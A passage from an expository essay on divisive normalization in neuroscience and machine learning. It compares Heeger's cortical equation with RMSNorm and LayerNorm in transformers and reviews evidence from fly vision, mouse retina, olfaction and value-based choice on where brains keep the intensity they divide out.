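Dividing by the estimated $v$ recovers the same pattern from both regions. The proportions are exact, but the values are 11% too large because the estimates of $v$ were 1.8 and 18 instead of 2 and 20. The estimate is typically off by about a third with four filters and about 7% with 100, so a larger pool helps as long as all its members share the multiplier.

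Coen-Cagli and colleagues also allow pattern values to be correlated. Two filters along the same contour often respond together, so large outputs from both are weaker evidence of a large multiplier than large outputs from two filters that seldom respond together. Their model therefore gives correlated pairs less weight in the pool.

### The multiplier is information too

The faint and bold regions in the table look identical after division. Multiplying by one more number, 1.8 or 18, would restore the original outputs exactly. Efficient coding gives a reason not to have all four neurons carry that number, but it doesn't explain why the brain would lose it. Coen-Cagli and colleagues write that vision as a whole has to infer both the pattern and the multiplier. They assume that V1 firing rates represent the pattern, because the pattern holds the information specific to each patch.

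Removing the multiplier completely would create a new dependence between the responses. If two responses always form a vector of length one and the first is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8. With many neurons, this constraint is weak for any particular pair but never disappears.

Sinz and Bethge study the rescaling that removes the most dependence from a round cloud of filter outputs. It keeps each vector's direction but changes its length, so that the new lengths are distributed like those of Gaussian vectors. The new length always increases with the old, so information about contrast is preserved, but in a very narrow range. For 100 filters, about 95% of the new lengths would fall between 8.6 and 11.4, however widely contrast varied, and a little noise could hide the differences.

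Ordinary divisive normalization falls short of this ideal. Sinz and Bethge found that substantial dependence remained even with the best fixed semi-saturation constant. Natural contrasts vary too widely for one response curve, which leaves responses to many strong inputs near the ceiling and responses to many weak ones near zero. The ideal curve would avoid this, but it starts well above zero and never levels off, unlike the curves of recorded neurons.

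Adaptation is a more plausible solution. Sinz and Bethge simulated eye movements over photographs and let the constant follow the local contrast, which brought the result close to the ideal. Neurons do shift their response curves in this way. Wainwright and colleagues had already derived a reason for the shift. If the contrast of everything in view doubles, the best constant also doubles and the best weights stay the same. A neuron whose constant rises from 10% to 20% then responds to a 40% grating as it previously did to a 20% one. To recover the absolute contrast from this response, the rest of the brain would also need some information about the neuron's state of adaptation.

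### Other reasons to divide

Removing redundancy is one of eleven possible roles for divisive normalization that *Normalizing the Normalizers* lists, and several of them could apply at once.

One reason is to make good use of a neuron's limited range of firing rates. If the steepest part of its response curve sits near the prevailing contrast, small changes in contrast produce clear changes in firing. This benefits each neuron separately, so it does not explain why some neighbours should be weighted more heavily than others in the divisor.

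Another reason is to make responses easier to decode. Suppose a downstream neuron has to detect the pattern (0.7, 0.7) and ignore (1, 0) and (0, 1). It could add the two inputs and fire if the sum exceeds 1.2. But at twice the contrast, (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and the neuron fires when it shouldn't. Dividing the inputs by their vector length first makes the same threshold work at every contrast. A divisor that all the input neurons share works best here, because it preserves the ratios between their responses.

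The evidence for tuned pools therefore suggests that easy decoding is not the whole explanation. The change in preferred grating size with contrast suggests the same, because it means the pattern of activity also depends on contrast. Efficient coding predicts both effects. But they are moderate departures from a shared divisor, so normalization may still make decoding easier in practice.

Other evidence links gain control to natural scenes but doesn't establish its purpose. Mante, Frazor and colleagues (2005) found that brightness and contrast vary independently across patches of natural images, but not in artificial images with matched spectral characteristics. They also found that the adjustment for brightness in the thalamus had the same effect at all contrasts, which is consistent with this independence.

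### Dividing only when centre and surround belong together

A pool helps to estimate the multiplier only if its members share that multiplier. Two patches of a zebra's coat probably do, but a patch of coat and the grass behind it probably don't. Coen-Cagli and colleagues therefore made the pool depend on the image. Their model has 8 filters at the centre and 64 surrounding filters, which are grouped by orientation into four sets. For each image, it calculates the probability that the centre shares a multiplier with each set, or with none, and uses these probabilities to weight the corresponding divisors.

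The surround joins the pool when it resembles the centre, which suppresses responses within a uniform texture and makes the boundary between two textures stand out. The surround is also more likely to join at higher contrast. A grating that extends slightly beyond the receptive field therefore recruits the surround at high contrast but not at low contrast, which is another explanation for why V1 neurons prefer larger gratings when contrast is low. A weakly driven surround can also raise the response in this model, whereas standard normalization can only suppress it.

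Experiments with natural images favour a flexible pool. In *Centre-surround interactions in response to natural scene stimulation* (2005), natural surrounds changed the responses of 67 of 111 macaque V1 neurons, mostly by suppressing them. Phase scrambling, which breaks up contours but keeps the mix of orientations and stripe widths, weakened the effect in 47 of the 67. In later recordings from 91 macaque neurons, extending selected images beyond the receptive field cut the average response to 34% of its original level, but only to 82% when the added part was scrambled. Rotating the surround also weakened suppression, which fell along with the probability that the surround and centre shared a multiplier. Rotation hardly changed the surround's drive, so it should have made little difference to suppression if the pool were fixed.

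Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, tested what this account predicts about correlations between neurons. They assume that a neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial because the pattern value is uncertain. If two neurons share a multiplier, uncertainty about it makes them fluctuate together. A larger image gives more evidence about the multiplier, so it should reduce their correlation. If the neurons have separate multipliers, a larger image mainly reduces the fluctuations they do not share, so their correlation should rise.

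In natural images, a shared multiplier fitted best for overlapping receptive fields, and separate multipliers mostly fitted better for non-overlapping ones. The model therefore predicts that enlarging an image lowers correlations between neurons whose receptive fields overlap and raises them between neurons whose receptive fields don't. Recordings from macaque V1 confirmed both changes. Accounts based on response range or easy decoding don't predict these opposite effects, although the model's prediction also depends on the assumption about what the fluctuations mean.

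### Sparse and predictive coding

Sparse coding and predictive coding are two other theories with roots in efficient coding. In sparse coding, a population reconstructs its input from a few active features. In predictive coding, higher areas predict the input to lower ones, and the lower areas pass on only the error. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, show that the two become identical in a two-layer network with linear feedback, apart from details of how the weights stay bounded. The responses $s$ then follow

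$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto A^{T}(x - As) - H(s)$$

Here $x$ is the input, the columns of $A$ are the features, and $x - As$ is the prediction error. The function $H$ suppresses each neuron's response according to that neuron's own activity.

A single neuron shows how this can amount to division. If its feature has length one and its drive is $d$, the response settles where $d = s + H(s)$. With $H(s) = s^2/(1-s)$, this gives

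$$s = \frac{d}{1 + d}$$

which is the normalization equation with a ceiling and a semi-saturation constant of one. Other choices of $H$ give other curves. Lian and Burkitt trained their network on ten natural images, and it learned receptive fields like those in V1, with responses that level off as contrast rises. Sparse and predictive coding are therefore compatible with normalization, but they do not require it, because the shape of the curve depends on the choice of $H$. In the scale mixture, by contrast, division follows from the statistics of the images.

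Recent tests of predictive coding have had mixed results. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* (2026) reports that responses depend on how predictable an image patch is from its surroundings, even after controlling for local contrast. But neurons were most sensitive to the predictability of complex features, even in areas tuned to simple ones, contrary to predictive coding models. In *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* (2026), stimuli that were predictable from a learned sequence evoked responses as large as the same stimuli did in a neutral context, so there was no sign that feedback subtracts predicted input. The researchers suggest that feedback instead increases the gain for surprising stimuli.

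## Is normalization in a transformer the same operation as in cortex?

The two formulas are almost the same. With the small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, and with the learned gains set to one, RMSNorm turns each component $x_i$ of a token's vector into

$$z_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Squaring this and multiplying the top and bottom by $n$ gives

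$$z_i^2 = n\,\frac{x_i^2}{n\epsilon + \sum_j x_j^2}$$

This is Heeger's equation with an exponent of 2, a ceiling of $n$ and a semi-saturation constant of $\sqrt{n\epsilon}$. In the circuit that Rawat and colleagues designed, the voltages follow the first formula, and the firing rates, which are squared voltages, follow the second.

Sharing a formula doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, which also depends on the size of the constant and on which units make up the pool.

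| Term | Primary visual cortex | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | About 10% contrast, in the middle of the everyday range | About 0.00001, far below the usual mean square |
| Pool | Neurons that respond to nearby places, with more weight on similar orientations | All components of one token's vector, with equal weight |
| Exponent | Between about 1 and 3.5, depending on the neuron | Always 2 |
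| Sign | Firing rates cannot be negative | Components can be negative |
| Mean | Not part of the equation | LayerNorm subtracts it, RMSNorm does not |
| Gain | Each neuron has its own ceiling | Each component has its own learned gain |

### A constant too small to notice

In the V1 example, responses reach half their maximum at 10% contrast, so a contrast of 100% is only ten times the constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.00001 as the usual $\epsilon$ in LayerNorm. With that value, the squared outputs for a vector with 4,096 components reach half their maximum at a length of about 0.2. If the components are around 1 in size, the vector's length is 64, more than 300 times as large. The squared outputs are then at 99.999% of their maximum, so increasing the length further has almost no effect on them.

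In principle, even a tiny constant $\epsilon$ preserves information about the input's length. If the input has a mean square of $m$, the output has a mean square of $q = m/(\epsilon + m)$, so $m = \epsilon q/(1-q)$. *Normalizing the Normalizers* points out that such constants make normalization invertible. But with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, inputs with mean squares of 1 and 100 give outputs with mean squares of about 0.99999 and 0.9999999. Language models often compute in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, too few to distinguish these values. With a constant of 1, the output mean squares would be 0.5 and 0.99.

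If $\epsilon$ is zero, RMSNorm discards the length and nothing else. All positive multiples of a vector give the same output, because the factor cancels. Conversely, two vectors $x$ and $y$ with the same output must be positive multiples of each other:

$$\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} = \frac{y}{\text{RMS}(y)} \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{\text{RMS}(x)}{\text{RMS}(y)}\,y$$

According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the normalized output always lies on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose shape depends only on the learned gains.

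### Pool and exponent

A V1 neuron's normalization pool is weighted toward particular locations and visual features. Burg and colleagues found that filters with similar orientations divided each other more, and *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* describes the same bias for similar visual features more generally. RMSNorm instead divides every component by the same number, computed from all of them, so the division itself never changes the ratios between components.

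The pool also covers only one token. Stripes just outside a V1 neuron's receptive field can suppress it, but neighbouring tokens don't contribute to a token's divisor. Tokens affect each other through attention instead, where softmax also performs a division. Some models add a normalization step in attention with a smaller pool, which covers only the query or the key of a single head. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that this step, too, removes most of the information in the vector's length. Without this step, doubling a key's length would double its score.

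The exponent of 2 is close to the V1 average. It also makes the divisor the same for any set of perpendicular axes, unlike an exponent of 1 or 3, because the sum of squares is the vector's squared length. The formula therefore still holds when a transformer spreads a feature such as displeasure over thousands of components, provided $x_i$ is the size of the feature along its own direction.

### Sign, mean and learned gains

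A transformer component of −3 adds 9 to the sum of squares in RMSNorm's divisor, while a neuron with a negative drive stays silent and adds nothing. This difference matters less than it seems to, because V1 contains neurons with opposite preferences. For example, one neuron prefers light on the left and dark on the right, and another prefers the reverse. Such a pair can represent one signed number $x$, with drives of $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$. One drive is always zero, so their squares add up to $x^2$, which is what a component of $x$ adds in RMSNorm.

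LayerNorm differs from cortical normalization in subtracting the mean, which RMSNorm does not do. Adding the same number to every component therefore changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's. With two components, LayerNorm turns (30, 10), (60, 20) and (30, 29) all into (1, −1), so it loses even the ratio between the components. With thousands of components, subtracting the mean removes only one direction out of thousands, the one along which all components are equal.

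Each learned gain resembles the ceiling $\gamma$ of a neuron. In a pre-norm transformer, where each layer normalizes its own copy of the stream, the gains add nothing to what the model can compute, because the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix that could absorb them. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that they still help training. The gains make up less than 0.01% of the parameters in a billion-parameter model. Removing them from a model with 120 million parameters raised its final loss (average prediction error) by about 0.028, or 0.015 when the learning rate was retuned.

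A transformer applies the gains after the division, so a component with a near-zero gain still adds to the divisor but passes on almost nothing. *Representational subspaces with different levels of abstraction in transformers* (Robinson, Conwell and Bonner, 2024) found near-zero gains for about 97% of the components in early layers of the language model Llama-2, and for about 45% in those of an image model. These components may resemble neurons that suppress others without driving the next stage, but the resemblance is uncertain because a large weight in the next matrix can undo a small gain.

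### Which differences matter in practice?

*Normalizing the Normalizers* tested several of these terms in 2016. Its general formula subtracts the mean of one group of units, then divides by the square root of a constant plus the mean square of a second group. In layer normalization, both groups are the whole layer and the constant is zero. In the version closest to cortex, the groups are local and the constant can be above zero. Batch normalization compares a unit's activity with its activity on other training examples.

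The table shows results for image classification, where higher accuracy is better, and for two recurrent language models, where lower perplexity means better predictions. The LSTM was a standard language model design at the time.

| | Image accuracy | LSTM perplexity | Simple recurrent network perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 75.7% | 115.7 | 147.6 |
| Layer normalization | 72.1% | 119.2 | 149.1 |
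| Layer normalization with a constant | 80.8% | 102.5 | 118.8 |
| Local pool with a constant | 80.6% | 103.7 | 118.8 |

Ordinary layer normalization made all three networks worse, while the version with a constant improved all three. The size of the pool hardly mattered. The constant may not account for all of the improvement, because the modified layer normalization also dropped the learned gains and offsets, and the team moved some normalization steps in the LSTM. When a deeper image network learned a separate constant for each layer, the constants shrank with depth and approached zero in the last convolutional layer.

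These were small networks, and none was a transformer. Their results suggest that keeping some information about overall strength can help, but they don't suggest that a large $\epsilon$ would improve a current language model, which has other ways to keep that information.

Normalization may also help a network for reasons unrelated to the activity it produces. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) trained networks of excitatory and inhibitory units to classify pictures of clothing with randomly shifted brightness. Built-in layer normalization raised accuracy, especially when the shifts were large. The researchers then replaced it with two groups of inhibitory units, one that subtracted and one that divided, and trained them to normalize the excitatory activity.

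The inhibitory units learned to do so, but their networks were still less accurate than those with built-in layer normalization. The gap closed only when the researchers also normalized the error signals that adjust the connections during training. Subtracting the mean from those signals was enough, while rescaling them had little effect. So in these networks, the benefit of layer normalization came from its effect on learning. Heeger's equation describes only activity, so evidence that cortex divides its responses does not show that cortex gains this benefit.

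### How the rest of the vector can replace the constant

A transformer can reproduce the V1 contrast curve even if $\epsilon$ is zero. Suppose a token's vector contains a feature of size $a$ and, at right angles to it, a reference component of size 1 that is the same for every input. The vector's length is $\sqrt{a^2+1}$. After normalization to a length of one, the feature's coordinate is $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$, and its square is

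$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+1}$$

This is Heeger's equation with an exponent of 2 and a semi-saturation constant of 1. The values below come from the formula, not from measurements of a model.

| Feature size $a$ | Squared feature coordinate | Feature coordinate | Reference coordinate | Feature coordinate without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
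| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |

The squared coordinates equal the V1 responses to contrasts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in the earlier example, because those contrasts are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the constant. Without the reference component, the feature is the whole vector, so normalization gives it a coordinate of 1 whatever its size.

Because of the reference, intensity changes the vector's direction. As $a$ grows from 0.5 to 4, the angle between the vector and the reference increases from 27 to 76 degrees, and normalization doesn't change that angle. The next layer can also use the reference coordinate, which helps at high intensities because between $a = 4$ and $a = 8$ the normalized feature coordinate rises by only about 2%, while the normalized reference coordinate falls by half.

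A third component at right angles to both, of size $b$, produces suppression:

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2+1}$$

With $a = 1$, raising $b$ from 0 to 4 lowers the squared feature coordinate from 0.50 to 0.06. In the V1 example, adding a 40% grating had the same effect on the response to a 10% grating.

If the reference has size $r$ instead of 1, the squared coordinate reaches half its maximum at $a = r$. In an actual vector, $r$ is the length of the part at right angles to the feature. A single feature is probably small compared with the rest of a vector that has thousands of components, and small features hardly saturate. With $r = 10$, for example, doubling $a$ from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the feature coordinate, from 0.100 to 0.196.

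This works only if the rest of the vector keeps roughly the same length. If the word "vile" lengthened only the part of the vector representing displeasure, the next layer could still distinguish it from "disappointing". If "vile" lengthened every part by the same factor, normalization would remove the difference between the two words. And if unrelated features lengthened the rest of the vector, displeasure would appear weaker than it was.

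### Large components that hardly change

A large, steady component would protect against such interference. If it has size 100 and everything else together has a length between 0 and 20, the whole vector's length stays between 100 and 102, so normalization divides every input by nearly the same number. This preserves the features' intensities almost exactly, but on a smaller scale that the next layer's weights would have to correct.

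Language models contain large components of this kind. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined four models and found that in each, a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream had unusually large values for most tokens. In Qwen3-Next, for example, one dimension consistently exceeded all the others. The gains applied after normalization were much smaller for these dimensions than for the rest, for instance 0.006 compared with an average of 1. The large values therefore affect the divisor much more than they affect the next layer's input.

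Qiu and colleagues also trained two-billion-parameter models to test whether the large values were useful. The clearest comparison uses models with an extra gate in the attention layer, which reduces other kinds of extreme values. Capping all values in the stream at 10 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.957 to 1.960. Another version multiplied each component by a learned number just before normalization, which lowered the largest value in the stream from 2,800 to 640 and the loss to 1.954.

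Those learned numbers weight the components differently in the divisor, a little like the pool that Burg and colleagues learned from macaque recordings. But all the components share one divisor, while each filter in the macaque model has its own.

The experiments support the view that large components help set the scale of the others, but they do not establish that later layers use these components as a reference for intensity. A large component that stays constant across inputs acts like a semi-saturation constant. If its size varied with the input, it would instead scale all the other features up or down together, like a change in gain.

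### Numbers stored as ratios

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) deliberately used a reference component in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, where they needed a transformer to look up a stored number. Attention that averages over $i$ tokens can easily compute a count divided by $i$, but the same count then gives different values at different positions. A count of 3 becomes 0.3 after 10 tokens and 0.06 after 50.

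Their solution, the layer-norm hash, stores a number $x$ together with a 1 that has undergone the same division:

$$\phi(x/i,\,1/i) = \text{LayerNorm}\!\left(\frac{x}{i},\,\frac{1}{i},\,-\frac{x}{i},\,-\frac{1}{i}\right)$$

The negative copies make the mean zero, so subtracting it has no effect. Rescaling the vector to length 1 then cancels $i$, so the result depends only on $x$. For a count of 3, both (0.3, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.02) point in the direction of (3, 1). The dot product of two hashes equals 1 only if they have the same $x$.

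Here normalization removes the unwanted scale, while the reference preserves the number. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) still uses this method, and also turns $v$ into $1/v$ by swapping the number and its reference.

The hash also saturates, as V1 does. The match between the hashes of 1 and 2 is 0.95, but the match for 99 and 100 is within about five billionths of 1. A transformer with precise enough arithmetic can still tell 99 and 100 apart, but a little noise would hide the difference.

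The construction proves what suitable weights could do, but it doesn't show that training produces such weights. It also requires a layer that can select part of the residual stream before normalizing it. An ordinary pre-norm model normalizes the whole stream, so the rest of the stream would enter the divisor too.

### Why length still matters in the residual stream

Most transformers have a second way to keep information about strength, because the longer the residual stream vector is, the less later updates change its direction.

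Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, derive this by treating the layers as a continuous process. They write a token's vector as its length $r$ times its direction $\theta$. In a pre-norm model, the direction then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{1}{r}\,A_\perp$$

Here $A_\perp$ is the part of the layer's update at right angles to $\theta$. The remaining part changes only the length.

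An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns it by 5.7 degrees if the vector has length 10, and by 0.6 degrees if it has length 100. After 20 such updates in the same direction, the shorter vector has turned by 63 degrees and the longer one by 11. The longer the vector, the more its existing contents count relative to what later layers add. Its length might reflect how strongly earlier layers responded, or how many of them have added something.

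This effect depends on where the model normalizes. In the table, $x$ is the stream, $F$ is an attention or feedforward layer, $N$ is normalization and $\alpha$ is a learned step size.

| Placement | Next vector | Length of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $N(x + F(x))$ | Fixed |
| Pre-norm | $x + F(N(x))$ | Can vary |
| Peri-norm | $x + N(F(N(x)))$ | Can vary |
| nGPT | $N(x + \alpha N(F(x)))$ | Fixed |

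The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. Every layer reset the activation vector's length, so the vector could carry information about a signal's strength to the next layer only in its direction.

Repeated normalization of the stream can also separate intensity from sign. For example, suppose a normalized vector has approval as its first component and a reference as its second. A glowing review is close to (1, 0), a neutral one is (0, 1) and a furious one is close to (−1, 0). If a layer adds 2 to the first component, the next normalization produces about (1, 0), (0.89, 0.45) and (1, 0), respectively. The glowing and furious reviews now have nearly the same vector, and both differ from the neutral one.

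The GPT and Llama families made pre-norm the usual choice. In peri-norm models, a second normalization sets the size of each update, so a layer can't signal strength by making a larger update unless it also changes the update's direction. The learned gains after this second normalization affect what the model can compute, as Wang and colleagues note, because no matrix follows that could absorb them. In the Trinity model, Sirovatka and colleagues start these gains at $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. If $L$ updates of that size point in unrelated directions, their sum has a root mean square of about 1, which limits how much the residual stream grows at the start of training.

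Karagodin and colleagues compared placements of normalization in a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and uses each token's vector as its query, key and value. The tokens' directions gradually converge, and each later layer changes them less. The rate of change falls exponentially with depth in post-norm but only as the inverse cube of depth in pre-norm, so late layers keep more influence in pre-norm. Real transformers also have feedforward layers and learned matrices, which could counteract the convergence.

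In Heeger's model, a neuron passes on only its divided response. Nothing corresponds to the transformer's unnormalized residual stream, so the length of an earlier, undivided signal cannot limit how much that signal changes at later stages.

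## Where does a brain keep the intensity it has divided out?

A brain that divides its responses but still needs the intensity must divide incompletely, carry the intensity in other neurons, or carry it in another property of the same neurons' activity, such as timing. Primary visual cortex divides incompletely, because the semi-saturation constant lets total activity grow somewhat with contrast. Experiments on vision and smell have found examples of the other two solutions. Experiments on choice suggest that brains may lose some absolute quantities.

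### Separate neurons for brightness

Photoreceptors discount the background light by adapting to it, but adaptation takes time. When a fly passes from sun into shade, its photoreceptors are still partly set for sunlight, and their signals understate the contrast of objects in the shade. Yet fruit flies turn to follow a moving edge of a given contrast about equally strongly in bright and dim light. To correct the error, the fly's visual system needs a measure of luminance, the absolute amount of light.

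Ketkar, Gür and colleagues (2022), in *First-order visual interneurons distribute distinct contrast and luminance information*, looked for this signal in L1, L2 and L3, three types of neuron that receive input directly from the photoreceptors. They imaged calcium, which tracks a neuron's activity, while the brightness of a screen stepped up and down through five levels. L2 responded briefly to each step and then returned to its baseline, so it signalled only the change. L3 held a different level of activity at each brightness and responded most strongly to the darkest. L1 responded briefly to each change and then held a level of activity that varied with brightness.

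The researchers then silenced these neurons in flies walking on a floating ball and showed the flies moving edges of 100% contrast at five luminances. When the edges were darker than the background, silencing either L1 or L3 made the flies turn too little in dim light. Silencing L3 had the larger effect, as the same group had found in 2020. When the edges were brighter than the background, the flies underestimated them in dim light only if both L1 and L3 were silenced. So the flies use the luminance signal for both kinds of edge, but silencing one type of neuron at a time would not have revealed the signal's role for the brighter edges.

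The fly seems to keep luminance largely so that it can divide again. *Neural pathways and computations that achieve stable contrast processing* (2024) traces this second division to Tm1 and Tm9, two neuron types one stage further on. Tm1's responses to contrast no longer depend on luminance, and Tm9 boosts contrast in dim surroundings. A normalization model with shunting inhibition, pooled over nearby parts of the scene, explains both neurons' responses.

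Other functions need the brightness itself. The body clock, for example, has to track daylight whatever the contrast of the scene. In mammals it depends on M1 cells, a small class of the retinal ganglion cells that send signals from the eye to the brain. M1 cells contain their own light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, and also receive signals from the rods and cones.

Milner, Blume and colleagues (2025), in *Retinal Origins of Circadian Photoregulation's Specialized Dynamic Range and Temporal Integration*, recorded M1 cells from mice while raising the light in steps. In light that activated about 70 pigment molecules per rod per second, cells that relied heavily on rod input fired about 14 spikes per second above their baseline, already close to their maximum. Cells that relied more on melanopsin added only about 2 spikes per second at that level, but reached about 9 in light nearly 200 times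 as bright. Together, the two groups covered a much wider range of light levels than either could alone.

The team also delivered a fixed number of photons over periods from 30 milliseconds to 5 minutes. The light's intensity varied 10,000-fold across these periods, but the total number of spikes varied only about fivefold. The total number of spikes from M1 cells therefore roughly reflects the total number of photons, which suits a circadian clock that shouldn't be affected by passing shadows.

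Absolute brightness also reaches the visual system proper. In the mouse thalamus, *Melanopsin Contributions to Irradiance Coding in the Thalamo-Cortical Visual System* (2010) distinguishes "sustained" cells, whose firing kept rising over at least a millionfold range of light, from "transient" cells, which levelled off. *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* (2018) describes an artificial dawn, in which the light on isolated mouse retinas brightened a thousandfold over half an hour. The size of the light's flicker grew in proportion to its average brightness, so contrast stayed the same, but firing rates still rose across the population of ganglion cells. So the retina has specialized cells for brightness, and its other cells don't divide brightness out completely.

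### How the fly's antennal lobe normalizes odours

An animal following a scent trail has to recognize the odour at any concentration and also notice whether it is getting stronger. *The functional logic of odor information processing in the Drosophila antennal lobe* (Lazar, Liu and Yeh, 2023) describes an odour's identity and concentration as multiplied together in the responses of the fly's receptor neurons. This is similar to the shared multiplier in models of natural images, and the brain has to separate identity from concentration.

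In the fruit fly, all receptor neurons of one type send their signals to the same small cluster of connections in the antennal lobe, the brain's first stage of smell processing. Each projection neuron there receives direct input from one cluster and mostly inhibition from the others. This anatomy let Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, control the numerator and the divisor separately. They drove a projection neuron directly with a "private" odour, which activates only one type of receptor neuron, and mixed in a "public" odour, which activates many other types but not that one.

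The public odour suppressed the response to the private one, and more so at higher concentrations. The best description was

$$R = R_{\max}\,\frac{I^{1.5}}{\sigma^{1.5} + s^{1.5} + I^{1.5}}$$

Here $I$ is the firing rate of the receptor neurons that drive the projection neuron, and $s$ is the suppression from the other clusters. Because $s$ is in the divisor, it reduces responses to weak inputs by the largest proportion. If $s$ equals $\sigma$, for example, it lowers the response to an input of $\sigma$ from 50% to 33% of the maximum, but the response to an input four times as large only from 89% to 80%. Olsen and colleagues also tried an equation in which the public odour lowers the maximum, and so reduces all responses by the same proportion, but it fitted less well.

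The suppression $s$ grew in proportion to the total activity of the receptor neurons, which the team estimated from the voltage in the antenna. No single cluster seemed to dominate the pool, because strongly activating one other type of receptor neuron, at about 100 spikes per second, caused only weak suppression.

The model also predicted responses to odours that were not used to fit it, which is stronger evidence than a fit to known effects. Given only the direct input and the total receptor activity, it accounted for 95% of the variance in one type of projection neuron and 87% in another.

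To see how normalization affects a whole population, the team applied the equation to published responses of 24 receptor types to 176 odour stimuli. A single dimension, essentially overall stimulus intensity, accounted for 49% of the variance in the receptor responses. Letting each channel saturate separately barely changed that share, which rose to 52%. Adding the shared divisor made the channels less correlated and shrank the strongest population responses while hardly changing the weak ones. As a result, the overall size of the population's response is a much poorer measure of odour strength. But the recordings showed that higher total receptor activity made the projection neurons' responses briefer, so their timing may retain some information about intensity.

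### Concentration in the timing of spikes

In mammals, odour signals pass from the olfactory bulb, the counterpart of the antennal lobe, to the piriform cortex. In *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex*, Bolding and Franks (2017) recorded 459 neurons in the piriform cortex of awake mice and 126 in the bulb. They presented six odours, two of them at four concentrations spanning a 30-fold range.

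Total firing in the bulb did not change with concentration, and in the cortex it fell slightly. The number of cortical neurons that an odour activated and their average firing rate also stayed the same, but the timing of their firing changed. A first wave of activity came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the mouse began to inhale, at every concentration. A second wave peaked after 206 milliseconds at the lowest concentration and after 136 milliseconds at the highest, so the two waves moved closer together as the odour grew stronger.

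The researchers then trained a decoder on three versions of the recordings. One contained only which neurons had responded, another contained each neuron's spike count, and the third split the counts into 30-millisecond bins, which preserved the timing of the spikes. The table shows how many neurons the decoder needed to reach 90% accuracy. In the last column, it had to identify an odour at a concentration missing from its training data.

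| Information given to the decoder | Which odour? | Which concentration? | Which odour, at a new concentration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons responded | 145 | Never reached 90% | 310 |
| Spike counts | 115 | 425 | 370 |
| Spike counts in 30 ms bins | 75 | 210 | 425 |

Timing clearly helped the decoder identify the concentration. The differences in the two odour-identity columns were not statistically significant, so a list of active neurons identified the odour about as well as the full record.

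The two codes are not completely separate, though. A decoder could still identify the concentration from the list of active neurons much better than chance. The patterns of spike counts also changed with concentration, and at opposite ends of the 30-fold range they differed as much as the patterns for two different odours. *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* (Roland, Deneux and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that piriform patterns changed substantially over a 100-fold range. An odour's pattern therefore varies with concentration but remains stable enough for a decoder to recognize.

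The researchers also gave the decoder the start time of each inhalation, which the brain may not have. A delay has to be measured from some starting point, and the first wave could provide one because it arrives at nearly the same time whatever the concentration. It would then serve as a reference for timing, much as a reference component does for the length of a vector.

Decoding also does not show that mice use the timing. Bitzenhofer, Westeinde and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid odor processing by layer 2 subcircuits in lateral entorhinal cortex*, found that firing rates in this area similarly distinguish odours but depend only weakly on concentration, while spike timing can represent intensity. Mice needed the area to tell both odours and intensities apart quickly, but this does not show that they needed the timing. A direct test would shift the spikes in time without changing their number,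 and check whether the mouse misjudges the concentration.

### Value relative to the alternatives

A choice between options depends on how they compare, so a brain might discard their absolute value without much harm. *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience* (Louie and Glimcher, 2019) includes valuation and decision-making among the processes that involve normalization. The best-known neural evidence comes from Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), who reported that neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area signal a target's value relative to the alternatives.

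Under the simplest normalization equation, such a neuron can respond identically to targets of different value. With a maximum of 100 and a semi-saturation constant of 10, a target worth 10 among alternatives worth 20 in total produces a response of $100 \times 10/(10+30) = 25$. A target worth 5 with a single alternative worth 5 also produces $100 \times 5/(10+10) = 25$. A later stage that reads only this neuron can't tell that the first target is worth twice as much.

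The population as a whole retains some information about total value. Summed over all the targets, the responses are 75 in the first case and 50 in the second, so another brain area could still estimate the total value on offer, though less accurately as the values grew relative to the constant. An animal would need this estimate, or a separate signal of absolute value, to decide whether any of the offers is worth the effort.

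Normalization should also affect how people choose between options. With the same constants, options worth 10 and 8 produce responses of about 36 and 29, a difference of 7.1. Adding a third option worth 7 lowers these responses to about 29 and 23, a difference of 5.7. If the neurons are equally noisy in both cases, people should confuse the two better options more often when the third is present. In standard economic models of choice, a third option does not alter the relative preference between the other two.

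Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported this effect in monkeys and people in 2013. But in 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to find it in a direct replication and in a second experiment that tracked people's eye movements. People did look more at the third option when it was more valuable, so Gluth and colleagues proposed that value influences these decisions through attention rather than through a divisor. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie reanalysed the new data and replied that normalization did influence the choices.

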